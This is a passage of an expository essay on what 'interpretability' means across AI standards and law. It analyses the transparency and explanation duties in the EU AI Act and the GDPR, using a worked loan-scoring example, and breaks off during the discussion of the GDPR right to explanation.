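# What interpretability means in AI law, and whether disclosing information makes AI systems interpretable

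## What regulators ask for and what "interpretable" can mean

In the law on artificial intelligence (AI), interpretability means that people can make sense of what an AI system produces, such as a credit score or a ranking of job applicants. Several laws aim for this. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include those for credit scoring and recruitment, to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. A deployer is the organisation or person using the system, such as a bank, as opposed to the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must disclose its principal reasons.

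These laws require one party to give another information about a system or a decision. Whether such disclosure produces interpretability depends on what lawmakers mean by "interpretability". The term has at least four meanings in use, and a disclosure that succeeds under one can fail under another.

### Four meanings in use

Many computer scientists use "interpretable" to describe the model itself, the formula or program that turns inputs into an output. An interpretable model has a structure simple enough for a person to follow how it produces that output. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a German guide for small and medium-sized companies, likewise says that the structure alone must make the model understandable, without any explanation method applied later. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, give the example of a simple linear regression that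 predicts a country's population from past figures. A reasonably skilled person can see how the data lead to the forecast, but they add that showing a linear model's weights to a layperson "will likely mean nothing to them". So even in this sense, whether a model is interpretable depends on who is examining it.

Even skilled readers cannot understand neural networks with millions of parameters, and the word "interpretability" has come to be used differently for them. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) notes that some definitions centre on methods that study a system from outside, through its inputs and outputs. These methods are separate from the system and produce post-hoc explanations, which account for an output after the system has given it. One common form is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. Another is the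 counterfactual explanation, which states what changes to the inputs would have changed the decision.

A post-hoc explanation can be clear and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) sets two tests for any explanation method: whether it is faithful and whether it gives the user enough insight. Brundage and colleagues point out that faithfulness is hard to measure because anyone who could already anticipate a model's behaviour in all circumstances would not need the method. They worry that misleading explanations will create "unjustified trust".

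The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, uses "interpretability" in another sense in its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. One chapter of the framework, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines it as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". The chapter defines explainability separately, as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation".

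The reasoning behind this split comes from experimental psychology. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, published by NIST, Broniatowski (2021) argues that people prefer to base decisions on a simple, meaningful summary, and that detailed accounts of a mechanism are mostly useful to technical specialists. One of the paper's examples is a car's "check engine" light. The explanation for the light is that the car's software has detected irregular fuel flow, but a driver who knows nothing about fuel flow can still interpret the light as a sign to take the car to a mechanic.

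The distinction between interpretation and explanation is less clear for decisions about people. In Broniatowski's example, an algorithm recommends rejecting a would-be tenant. The interpretation is that the applicant poses a risk because of a missing rental history, and the explanation is a set of coefficients and a result below the threshold. But a landlord who tells the applicant that the missing rental history led to the rejection is also making a claim about what produced the model's recommendation, and that claim can be false.

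In the remaining meaning, whether a system is interpretable depends on the reader. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write technical standards together, come close to this meaning in their latest document on the subject, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025). There, a system is explainable if the particular people it is meant for can "comprehend the reasons" for its behavior.

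Some researchers think an explanation should be useful as well as comprehensible. Broniatowski quotes Singh's definition, which requires an explanation to describe a model's behaviour well enough for a user to do tasks such as evaluating, predicting or improving it. Prediction has the advantage that experimenters can measure it by showing people a model and counting how often they guess its output correctly.

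In law the task is more often to contest a decision. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that EU law treats transparency as a means of contesting decisions and allocating responsibility, while research on explainable AI treats it as an end in itself. Their analysis covered the GDPR and the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, when the scope of the GDPR's right to an explanation was still in dispute. If they are right about the purpose, an accurate explanation still fails if it gives the person affected by the decision nothing they can use to contest it.

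### Definitions that conflict

ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), was meant to give the field a shared vocabulary. Its clause on trustworthiness has headings for explainability, predictability and transparency, but not for interpretability. The standard's definition of explainability appears in *Policy Principles for Enabling Transparency of AI Systems* (2022) by ITI, a trade association of technology companies. Under this definition, an explainable system can express the "important factors influencing the AI system results" in terms that people can understand.

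ITI and NIST describe explainability in contradictory ways. ITI takes explainability in the ISO/IEC sense to answer the question "why", while NIST assigns "why" to interpretability and "how" to explainability. But on the same page, ITI also recommends thinking of explainability as focused "more on the how".

ISO/IEC's two definitions differ in a way that matters more for the law. Under the 2022 wording, a system is explainable if it expresses the important factors in understandable form, whereas the 2025 wording requires that a particular audience be able to comprehend the reasons. A refusal letter that lists factors in ordinary words could meet the older definition but fail the newer one if its readers still cannot say why the lender refused them. The 2025 document uses a separate term for disclosure, "transparency", which requires only that "appropriate information about the system is communicated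 to relevant stakeholders". A company can meet this requirement even if no recipient understands the information.

NIST's usage also differs from that of researchers who judge a model by its structure. If a bank uses a neural network that no one can follow, but its staff know exactly what each score implies for lending, the output is interpretable under NIST's definition even though the model is not interpretable under the German guide's. A short formula is interpretable under the German guide's definition, but if nobody has compared its scores with repayment records, its output is not interpretable under NIST's.

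Some definitions of an explanation do not require it to be faithful. In the March 2025 draft of their specification, ISO/IEC distinguish a rationale, the information on which a decision was in fact based, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision whether or not it played any part. Putting either into understandable form counts as an explanation. In an example of a justification from Gyevnar and colleagues, a self-driving car stops for a pedestrian, and the account given is that stopping was lawful and safe. That account may be true and still reveal nothing about what made the car stop.

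In 2020, Brundage and colleagues, a large group from AI companies, universities and research institutes, said that "a lack of consensus on what interpretability means" was one reason outsiders struggle to verify claims about AI systems. They thought the term was hard to define precisely because its meaning depends on who is asking. They also recorded another proposal, to use "interpretability" for a model's behaviour as a whole and "explainability" for single decisions.

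Three years later, Nannini and colleagues reviewed policy documents, regulations and standards that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had produced since 2018. They found that the AI standards community had no agreed definition of either term. At the engineers' association IEEE, two separate working groups were preparing a guide and a standard on explainable AI.

Later standards have only partly changed this. ISO/IEC acknowledge in the 2025 specification that the field has "a certain terminological inconsistency", so they use "explainability" as an umbrella term and list methods for meeting "regulatory requirements labelled one way or another". A company whose customers must be able to interpret an output therefore consults the same list of methods as a company that must explain a decision. ISO (2025) has also published a taxonomy of the information that different parties may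 need about an AI system, which helps with deciding what to disclose.

NIST is revising its framework, whose wording had already changed once. A draft by NIST (2021) defined interpretability as a system providing output that people can use to make a meaningful decision. The German guide, published in 2026, still defines it by the structure of the model. The documents therefore now share a list of methods but not a definition. They do not bind a court, and a judge has to work out what a statute means from its own text and purpose.

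### Who receives the information

Broniatowski suggests that designers should ask "explainable or interpretable for whom?" The question also helps in reading a law, since a statute that requires disclosure specifies who receives the information.

To decide how far to rely on an output and when to depart from it, a deployer's staff need to know what it means, how often it is wrong and for whom it is less reliable. Broniatowski describes a system that puts a patient's chance of a bacterial infection at 5 to 10 percent and recommends against antibiotics. An expert doctor may still prescribe them if the patient is unusually susceptible to infection. A list of the model's coefficients would do little to help the doctor make that choice.

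An affected person is usually concerned with a single decision. Nannini and colleagues write that such people may need an explanation for contestability and recourse, meaning grounds to challenge the result and a way to get a different one. Both require facts about the individual case, such as what the records contained, which entry led to the unfavorable result, and whether that entry was correct. General statistics about the system's accuracy do not provide these facts.

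Brundage and colleagues note that a regulator is more likely to want to know how the model behaves across all the inputs it might receive. The regulator needs this to check, for instance, whether a lender treats one group of applicants worse than another. A court may need to understand both the individual decision and enough of the general rule to judge whether the decision was lawful. Regulators and courts can also call on experts, so they may be able to use material that a loan applicant could not understand.

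Legal drafts and policy papers often blur these roles by using the word "user". In the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, it meant the organisation now called the deployer. In ITI's paper, it means whoever interacts with the system. Nannini and colleagues complain that "end-users" in policy documents may refer to people who use the system or to people who receive the explanation. A promise that users can understand a credit score may therefore apply to the bank rather than the person being scored.

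### One refusal and five disclosures

An invented loan score illustrates the differences. The score starts at 50. Income adds 0, 20 or 40 points, and years at the current address add 0, 10 or 20. Each missed payment subtracts 30. An applicant needs 80 points to pass. Applicant A gets 20 points for income and 10 for the address, and has one missed payment. A's score is 50 + 20 + 10 − 30 = 50, so the lender refuses the loan. The table shows what A would learn from each disclosure on its own.

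| What the lender discloses | What A learns | What A still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The list of data used: income, years at address, missed payments | Which records to check for errors | Which entry counted against A, and by how much |
| The full rule | How the score of 50 came about, and every change that would bring it to 80 | Why the lender chose these points, and what a score of 50 implies about repayment |
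| The main reason: a missed payment | Which entry to dispute first | Whether the score would pass without it |
| A counterfactual: with no missed payment, the score would be 80 | That removing this one entry is enough | Whether some other change would also be enough |
| A note to the loan officer giving default rates at each score | Nothing, unless the officer passes it on | How the score came about |

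With the full rule, A can do the sum without a computer. ISO/IEC's draft calls this simulatability, meaning that people can apply the criteria mentally and obtain the output. A can also find things that the lender never mentioned. The top band for income would give a score of 70 and the top band for address a score of 60, so neither is enough alone. Together they give 50 + 40 + 20 − 30 = 80, which is a second way to pass even with the missed payment on record. An applicant with two missed payments cannot pass, because the best possible score is then 50, and this might well interest a regulator.

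The counterfactual is true but omits the second route. How much it helps A depends on whether the missed payment is a clerical error. If it is, A knows that correcting it will secure the loan. If A really did miss the payment, the counterfactual describes something A cannot change.

Naming a main reason requires choosing a score to measure from, and the applicant does not see that choice. Measured from the starting score of 50, A's income contributes +20, the address +10 and the missed payment −30. Measured from the best possible score of 110, the figures are −20, −10 and −30. Both are correct feature attributions for the same decision. The missed payment lowers the score most in both, but income helps A in the first and hurts A in the second.

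The note on default rates helps the loan officer. Suppose it shows that 20 in 100 borrowers with a score of 50 failed to repay, compared with 5 in 100 with a score of 80. The officer can now judge how much risk the refusal avoids and whether a guarantor would offset it. The officer is then interpreting an output in NIST's sense, without having seen the points.

In this example, A learns more from the full rule than from any other disclosure, but only because the rule is so simple. It has three inputs, and a missed payment lowers the score by 30 points whatever A's income or address. Suppose instead that the model has thousands of interacting terms, so that the effect of a missed payment depends on A's income, the age of the account and hundreds of other entries in combination. A hundred inputs form 4,950 pairs, not counting larger groups. The lender could disclose every term, and A could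 use a computer to reproduce the score, but A still couldn't say in general how many points a missed payment takes off. A would need a systematic search to find a way to reach 80. For still larger models, ISO/IEC's draft states that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually hold a model's criteria in an intelligible way.

Secrecy and complexity are separate obstacles to understanding an algorithm. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, takes this distinction from the computer scientist Ed Felten, who separates confidential algorithms from those that specialists understand well but that are too complex for a layperson to grasp clearly. Publishing the formula removes only the first obstacle. ITI similarly argues against compulsory access to source code on the grounds that it would not show how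 a system reached a decision. ITI speaks for companies with an interest in keeping code private, and its argument is stronger for applicants than for regulators, whose experts could run a disclosed model on thousands of test cases and look for patterns. A would have to rely on a main reason or a counterfactual produced by a post-hoc method. A could check such a statement against the points rule in a minute, but would have to trust that it was faithful to the complex model.

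## The EU AI Act: enabling deployers to interpret a system's output

The EU AI Act of 2024 places most of its requirements for high-risk systems on providers, who must meet them before putting a system on the market. Article 13 covers transparency towards deployers, Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article 86 covers an affected person's right to an explanation. The European Commission's pages for *Article 13*, *Article 14*, *Article 86* and *Annex IV* give the wording current as of July 2026. None of these provisions defines "interpret" or "explain".

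### What the provider must build and hand over

Article 13(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The type and degree of transparency must be suited to helping the provider and the deployer meet their obligations under Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. For a bank that buys a credit-scoring system, these obligations include following the provider's instructions for use and assigning people to oversee the system.

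The rest of Article 13 concerns those instructions, which deployers must be able to understand. Most of the required contents would suit any complex product: what the system is for, how accurate it is, which foreseeable circumstances could cause harm, and what hardware and maintenance it needs. A few items deal directly with explanation or interpretation, as do parts of Article 14 and Annex IV.

| Provision | What the provider must supply | For whom | Qualification |
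|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13(1) | A design transparent enough for interpreting the output and using it appropriately | Deployer | "sufficiently" |
| Article 13(3)(b)(iv) | A description of the system's capabilities for giving information relevant to explaining its output | Deployer | "where applicable" |
| Article 13(3)(b)(vii) | Information for interpreting the output and using it appropriately | Deployer | "where applicable" |
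| Article 13(3)(d) | A description of the oversight measures, including technical measures that make outputs easier to interpret | Deployer | None |
| Article 14(4)(c) | A system that enables overseers to "correctly interpret" its output | Deployer's overseers | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| Annex IV, point 2(b) | Documentation of the general logic, the key design choices and the relevance of the parameters | Authorities and assessment bodies | "as applicable" |
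| Annex IV, point 2(e) | An assessment of the technical measures needed to make outputs easier to interpret | Authorities and assessment bodies | "as applicable" |

The phrase "where applicable" matters most for the item on explaining outputs, where it can mean that a provider describes an explanation function only if the system has one. It is harder to understand in the item on interpreting outputs, because Article 13(1) covers every high-risk system. Information for interpreting the output should therefore always be relevant, except perhaps where the output is a control signal that no person reads.

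Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, and override the output or stop the system. The requirement to interpret the output "correctly" goes beyond Article 13 and implies that an overseer can misinterpret it. Article 14 also mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available", but only as an example of what to take into account.

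Annex IV sets out the contents of the technical file that a provider keeps for national authorities and for the independent bodies that assess some systems before sale. The file contains much more about the model's workings than the deployer receives. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the instructions for use as partly a subset of this file. Schnurr thinks that giving deployers only a selection makes the information easier to understand and protects the provider's trade secrets. The bank may therefore never see the "relevance of the different parameters", although the regulator can.

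According to Recital 72, the system's design should let deployers "understand how the AI system works", whereas Article 13(1) refers only to interpreting its output. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but are not binding.

### What the affected person can obtain

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one used for credit scoring or recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems. EU or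 national law can restrict it further, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

This last condition could leave Article 86 with little effect, since the GDPR already gives people a right to information about certain automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published a commentary noting that the Article 86 right entered the Act "relatively quietly" and may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR right. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), counts the article as a success of its lobbying and says the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision.

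The accompanying recital, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171* page, supports BEUC's view that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. But the recital covers only decisions "based mainly upon" the system's output, while Article 86 requires only that the deployer decided "on the basis of" it. If a loan officer combines a score with an interview and a business plan, the article's wording covers the applicant, but the recital's may not.

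It is also uncertain whether the deployer has to explain the output itself. Schnurr thinks not, because the article refers to the system's role in the procedure. But the same sentence of the article also requires the deployer to explain the "main elements of the decision", and if a bank refuses everyone who scores below 80, the score is the main element. An applicant who learns only that the score was 50 cannot tell which record to dispute.

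Even a bank that wanted to say more might be unable to, because no provision expressly requires the provider to enable the bank to explain its decision. Article 13(1) ties the required transparency to obligations in Section 3 of Chapter III, whereas the applicant's right to an explanation from the bank is in Chapter IX.

### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The European Commission's 2021 proposal already contained the central phrase of Article 13(1), but with the ambiguous term "users" instead of the Act's "deployers". An undated draft on Algolia's *Article 14* page also has "users".

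Legislators kept the verb "interpret" despite early criticism. In 2022 Grady, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected in *The EU Should Clarify the Distinction Between Explainability and Interpretability* that the proposal neither defined the word nor specified how providers could demonstrate compliance. Grady also noted that a recital called for "explainable" systems while Article 13 required interpretable output, and considered these to be different requirements. A single decision tree, which reaches a result through a short series of questions, meets both. A random forest combines the results of up to thousands of such trees. Post-hoc methods can explain it imperfectly, but nobody can work out its output by examining one tree.

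Grady argued that the Act would ban random forests and neural networks from high-risk uses if "interpret" required a model that people can follow. Grady accepted that interpretability might matter most in bank lending but thought performance mattered more in traffic control or in speech recognition for emergency calls. Grady also worried that students who can see what an essay-grading system rewards could game it by writing to suit the system. Grady wanted the Act to define both terms and to require interpretability only where it outweighs safety or accuracy.

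The final Act contains neither the definitions nor the exception, but Article 13(3) lists "explain" and "interpret" in separate items, which suggests that the legislators distinguished between them. Schnurr thinks the Act's references to interpreting outputs match NIST's sense of the word, which concerns what an output means given the system's purpose. On that reading, the Act would not impose the ban Grady fears, but Schnurr's reading is an inference from the wording, and others have reached different conclusions.

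### Four readings of Article 13

The most demanding reading requires an interpretable model. Article 13(1) supports this reading because it regulates how the provider designs and develops the system, and a manual written afterwards cannot make an opaque design transparent. Recital 72 also supports it by referring to understanding how the system works. Schnurr reports a practical argument from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that developers should use interpretable models instead of black-box ones for high-stakes decisions. An overseer can then read the model's own rule without having to trust a separate method's account of it.

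Several parts of the Act are hard to reconcile with this reading. Article 13(1) refers to interpreting the system's output, not the model. If every model had to be understandable without interpretation tools, it would be odd for Article 14 to mention available tools, or for the item on explaining outputs to say "where applicable". Article 15 also requires appropriate accuracy, and Schnurr expects interpretable models generally to be less accurate than the best black boxes, though Rudin disputes this. The accuracy objection is weakest for credit scoring, since Schnurr accepts that specialised interpretable models can do relatively well on data in tables, and much stronger for systems that analyse video or text. On balance, the Act allows a provider to choose an interpretable model but does not require one.

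Others, including Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, think the new regulations implicitly require providers to supply post-hoc explanations for black-box models. The best evidence in the Act's text is Article 13(3)(d), which requires the instructions to describe the technical measures that make outputs easier to interpret, without the qualifier "where applicable". Annex IV requires the provider to assess which of these measures are needed. A post-hoc explanation might also help deployers notice errors in individual outputs, which general accuracy figures don't reveal. For example, knowing that a score is right nine times in ten does not help a loan officer notice that today's score rests on another customer's missed payment.

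But a "technical measure" need not be an explanation. A warning that an applicant is unlike anyone in the training data would also help an officer to interpret a score. Schnurr suggests showing the uncertainty of each output and thinks this may sometimes reduce risk more effectively than an explanation. Schnurr also cites a 2023 analysis by Panigutti and colleagues, who concluded that the Act does not mandate explanation methods and relies mainly on documentation, transparency and human oversight. They were studying the 2021 proposal, which did not include the right to an explanation now in Article 86. Post-hoc explanations can also misrepresent how a system reached its output. An overseer who believes a false explanation is not interpreting the output correctly, so supplying one could satisfy a duty to explain while defeating the purpose of Article 14.

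Schnurr thinks good instructions for use are generally enough. He distinguishes broad interpretability, which means understanding how a system works in general, from narrow interpretability, which means understanding why it produced a particular output. Information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations provides the broad kind and, Schnurr argues, often some of the narrow kind. Providers could build on model cards, which already cover a model's intended uses, training data, test results and known limitations, and add how the model fits into the wider system. Schnurr makes an exception where only an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation can reduce a particular risk, and wants guidelines for each sector to identify those cases.

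This reading fits the structure of Article 13 well. The Article's title refers to the "provision of information to deployers", and its list of required instructions includes information for interpreting the output. But paragraph 2 already requires clear and complete instructions. If these were always sufficient, the separate duty in paragraph 1 to design a transparent system would add almost nothing. Treating instructions as sufficient is also the cheapest reading for providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Booking.com were among the organisations that supported or gave input to the project behind Schnurr's paper, although CERRE states that they are not responsible for its contents. A regulator would want someone representing deployers or applicants to test the argument, though none of this makes it wrong.

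A system could also be judged by what deployers manage to do with it. Article 13(1) describes a result, enabling deployers to interpret and use the output, and Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) counts the ability to interpret outputs correctly among the key requirements of Article 14. To test this before sale, a provider could give loan officers a set of applications, some with scores known to be wrong, and count how often the officers rely on the correct scores and reject the wrong ones.

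Enabling deployers to interpret a system's output does not guarantee that they will, however, and a provider cannot be held responsible for a bank that has untrained staff use the system. The Act also sets no threshold for sufficient interpretability, and Schnurr notes how hard it is to define one. Schnurr describes a related problem in recruitment, where there is no agreed way to determine whether a candidate was the right choice. Experimenters therefore cannot easily count the cases in which a recruiter was right to follow the system. These problems limit what a test can prove in some fields, but they do not show that a provider may ignore evidence that typical deployers misread the output.

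Together, the provisions best support a combination of the last two readings. Every provider must supply instructions, and must do more if competent deployers cannot interpret the output correctly with those instructions alone. An interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation is necessary when no simpler measure would enable them to do so.

Many existing products would comply under some readings but not others. Suppose a provider sells the complex version of the loan score from the previous section, with thousands of interacting terms, and includes a table of default rates at each score. If the law requires an interpretable model, the provider must replace the product. If it requires a post-hoc explanation, the provider can keep the model and add a feature attribution for each applicant. If instructions are enough, the table of default rates, with the other required information, may already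 satisfy Article 13. If the test is proper use, nobody can tell whether the product complies until loan officers have tried it.

### Attempts to turn the text into checks

Researchers who have tried to write practical checks for the Act have not settled on one of these readings. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) catalogues ways to verify compliance. It groups the Act's obligations under eleven headings and divides the checks into controls, which examine documents and procedures, and tests, which examine how the system behaves.

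Their heading on transparency cites Article 13 and has separate entries for explainability and interpretability. To check explainability, an assessor tests whether the system explains its outputs understandably through a recognised method, such as feature attribution or a simpler surrogate model that imitates the original. In a second test, the assessor looks for images that highlight the regions of the input that mattered. The interpretability entry has only one control, which checks "interpretability for end users" by having the assessor confirm that the documentation or interface explains technical terms in plain language.

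The term Article 13 uses therefore gets the lighter check. A credit-scoring system could pass it by defining "default probability" in a glossary, even if no loan officer could tell a reliable score from an unreliable one. The entry also concerns end users rather than the deployers Article 13 protects. The explainability test is more demanding, but it checks only that the system gives an explanation in understandable form, not that the explanation is faithful. Under human oversight, the catalogue includes checks on manual override, supervision and audit trails, but none on whether overseers interpret outputs correctly, as Article 14 requires.

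Buscemi and colleagues do not present the catalogue as exhaustive and expect it to change as official guidance appears. They are also trying it out with the Swedish vehicle maker Scania on a system that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles, where explanations let engineers see why the system flagged certain network activity as an intrusion. These engineers are specialists who work with such data, so an explanation that works for them may not work for a bank employee or a recruiter.

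Sovrano and colleagues assumed that explanations are required and asked which methods best suit that requirement. They selected ten post-hoc methods that appear often in surveys of the field, and left out interpretable models used directly for prediction. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability (similar cases receive similar explanations) and sparsity (the explanation mentions few factors). ChatGPT drafted the ratings from the researchers' instructions, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature.

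A legal expert on the team decided which properties each provision requires. In this analysis, Article 86 requires sparse explanations because the reader is an affected person, while Articles 13 and 14 and Annex IV do not. The researchers then combined the ratings into a score out of 1 for each method under each provision. SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, scored highest under each provision, with 0.80 for Article 86, 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, and 0.76 for Annex IV.

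The results for Article 86 depend heavily on the averaging. The researchers divide each rating by 5, average the ratings within each of three groups of properties, and then average the groups. Resistance to manipulation counts half as much as the mandatory properties. SHAP gets 0.80 for robustness, 1.00 for faithfulness and 0.60 for sparsity, for an average of 0.80. Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, is rated 1 out of 5 for stability, the lowest possible rating, and 3 for resistance to manipulation. Its robustness is therefore (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ 1.5, or about 0.33. It still ranks second, with an average of 0.68, because it gets 0.70 for faithfulness and 1.00 for sparsity.

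Sovrano and colleagues classify stability as mandatory under Article 86, but a method with the worst stability rating comes second in their ranking because its explanations are short. Legal duties do not usually allow this kind of trade-off, and brevity would not excuse an explanation that changes each time someone runs the method. The ranking helps developers compare methods, but the researchers warn that the scores do not prove compliance. They did not test the methods on people, so a high score under Articles 13 and 14 is not evidence that a method helps deployers interpret outputs better.

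Practitioners view the same methods less favourably. For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight people in Europe who work on AI law, compliance or development, between December 2024 and March 2025. One, who runs an AI training company, described SHAP and similar tools as "too technical for most end-users". The interviewees mostly agreed that an explanation has to suit its reader and the field, and noted that the industry has no standard definition of explainability.

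Interviewees also criticised the Act as vague. One complained that it does not specify what counts as transparent or interpretable, and others predicted that companies would adopt superficial explanations just to comply. Interviewees asked for clearer standards, rules for individual sectors, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out ways of complying under supervision. Two believed that making a system more transparent makes it less accurate. Eight of the 50 people Dhaini and colleagues contacted agreed to be interviewed, and they may have had stronger views than the rest. The interviews are good evidence that experienced people find the text unclear, but weaker evidence of what companies will do once it applies.

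### Telling the deployer how far good models disagree

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to help deployers judge an individual output without explaining how the model works. The proposal builds on the fact that developers can usually train many models that have similar overall accuracy but decide some individual cases differently. An applicant refused by one model might have succeeded if the provider had happened to choose another. Deployers cannot tell from overall accuracy figures which applicants this affects.

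Their measure is the conflict ratio. The provider trains a set of models and keeps those whose accuracy is close to the best. For each person, the provider counts how many models give each answer and divides the smaller count by the total:

conflict ratio = min(number predicting yes, number predicting no) ÷ number of models

If 120 of 200 models would approve an applicant and 80 would refuse, the ratio is 80 ÷ 200 = 0.4. The ratio is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. A loan officer who sees a ratio of 0.4 beside a refusal knows the result depends heavily on which model the provider selected, and can examine the application more closely.

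Calculating the ratio need not take much computation. In an experiment with artificial data, Frohnapfel and colleagues made half of the cases impossible to predict, so the true conflict ratio was 0.5. When they trained 10,000 models on the same data, the models were too similar and showed much less conflict than there was. Just 200 models, each trained on a different random sample of the data, gave a good approximation. In a second experiment, with decision trees that predicted employment from US census survey data, they again found the least disagreement when every tree was trained on identical data.

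The results depend on which models count as comparable. In the employment experiment, the best model was right about 77.6 percent of the time, and any model within ten percentage points of that counted. This included models with 68 percent accuracy, which a bank might not consider a serious alternative. A low ratio also doesn't show that the models are right, because models trained on the same flawed records can all give the same wrong answer.

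Frohnapfel and colleagues cite Article 13(3)(b)(v) as their legal basis. It requires the instructions to cover, "when appropriate", the system's performance regarding "specific persons or groups of persons". They emphasise "specific persons", but a provider could reply that separate accuracy figures for age groups satisfy the same wording. The researchers add that a provider rarely knows whom a deployer will assess, so they want deployers to have a tool that calculates the ratio for each new case. They acknowledge that this exceeds the Act's current obligations for deployers.

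The conflict ratio would make an output easier to interpret in NIST's sense, because it helps the officer decide how much to rely on a score. It would help the applicant little, since they would learn that the models were closely divided on the decision but not which entry to correct.

### Application dates, standards and guidelines

Providers do not have to comply with Article 13 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed the requirements for high-risk systems when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The *Article 13* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. The Omnibus did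 not change the wording of Article 13.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. Before the Omnibus, the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026. The article is outside the chapter that contains the requirements for high-risk systems, which suggests that delaying those requirements need not delay the article. But the right it grants exists only for decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in that chapter.

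Harmonised standards could settle much of the disagreement over Article 13. These are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, and a provider's system is presumed to comply if the provider follows them. The Commission gave the task to CEN and CENELEC, which planned to publish in 2025. Frohnapfel and colleagues, writing before the Omnibus passed, expected the standards in the second half of 2026.

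The Commission's request does define accuracy, one kind of information that deployers will receive, as a system's capability to perform the task for which the provider designed it. It warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible measure. A provider that reports only the percentage of correct predictions may therefore be telling the deployer too little.

The law firm COBALT reports that the Commission has published guidelines on transparency under a different provision, Article 50. That article, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers duties such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and marking AI-generated content. A company can comply with it fully without helping anyone interpret a credit score.

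Where no harmonised standard exists, Annex IV requires the provider to describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet the requirements and to list any other standards it applied. A provider could list the ISO/IEC specification on explainability, but this would not create a presumption of compliance. Each provider would in effect choose its own reading of "interpret" and defend it in a file that the authorities can inspect but the deployer and the loan applicant normally cannot.

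## A refused phone contract in Austria: the "logic involved" in a decision

A loan applicant who cannot see the provider's file under the AI Act can turn to an older law, the GDPR. It has applied since 2018 to "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much a controller must tell people about an automated decision, in a case that began with a refused phone contract.

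Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A controller may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the controller relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person to have a human intervene, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and about the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Recital 71 includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" in its list of safeguards, but neither article uses the word "explanation".

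### The dispute over a right to explanation

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi (2017) argued against such a right in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They noted that Article 22(3) does not include an explanation among the safeguards a controller must provide, and a recital cannot create a duty that the articles omit. They also took the omission to be deliberate, because the European Parliament had proposed including an explanation in the article.

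They then considered the phrase "logic involved" in Article 15. The same phrase appears in Articles 13 and 14, which require a controller to inform people when it obtains their data. At that point there is usually no decision yet, so the controller can only describe how the system works in general. Because Article 15 uses the same words, and "envisaged consequences" also refers to the future, they concluded that a request under Article 15 yields the same general description, even after a decision.

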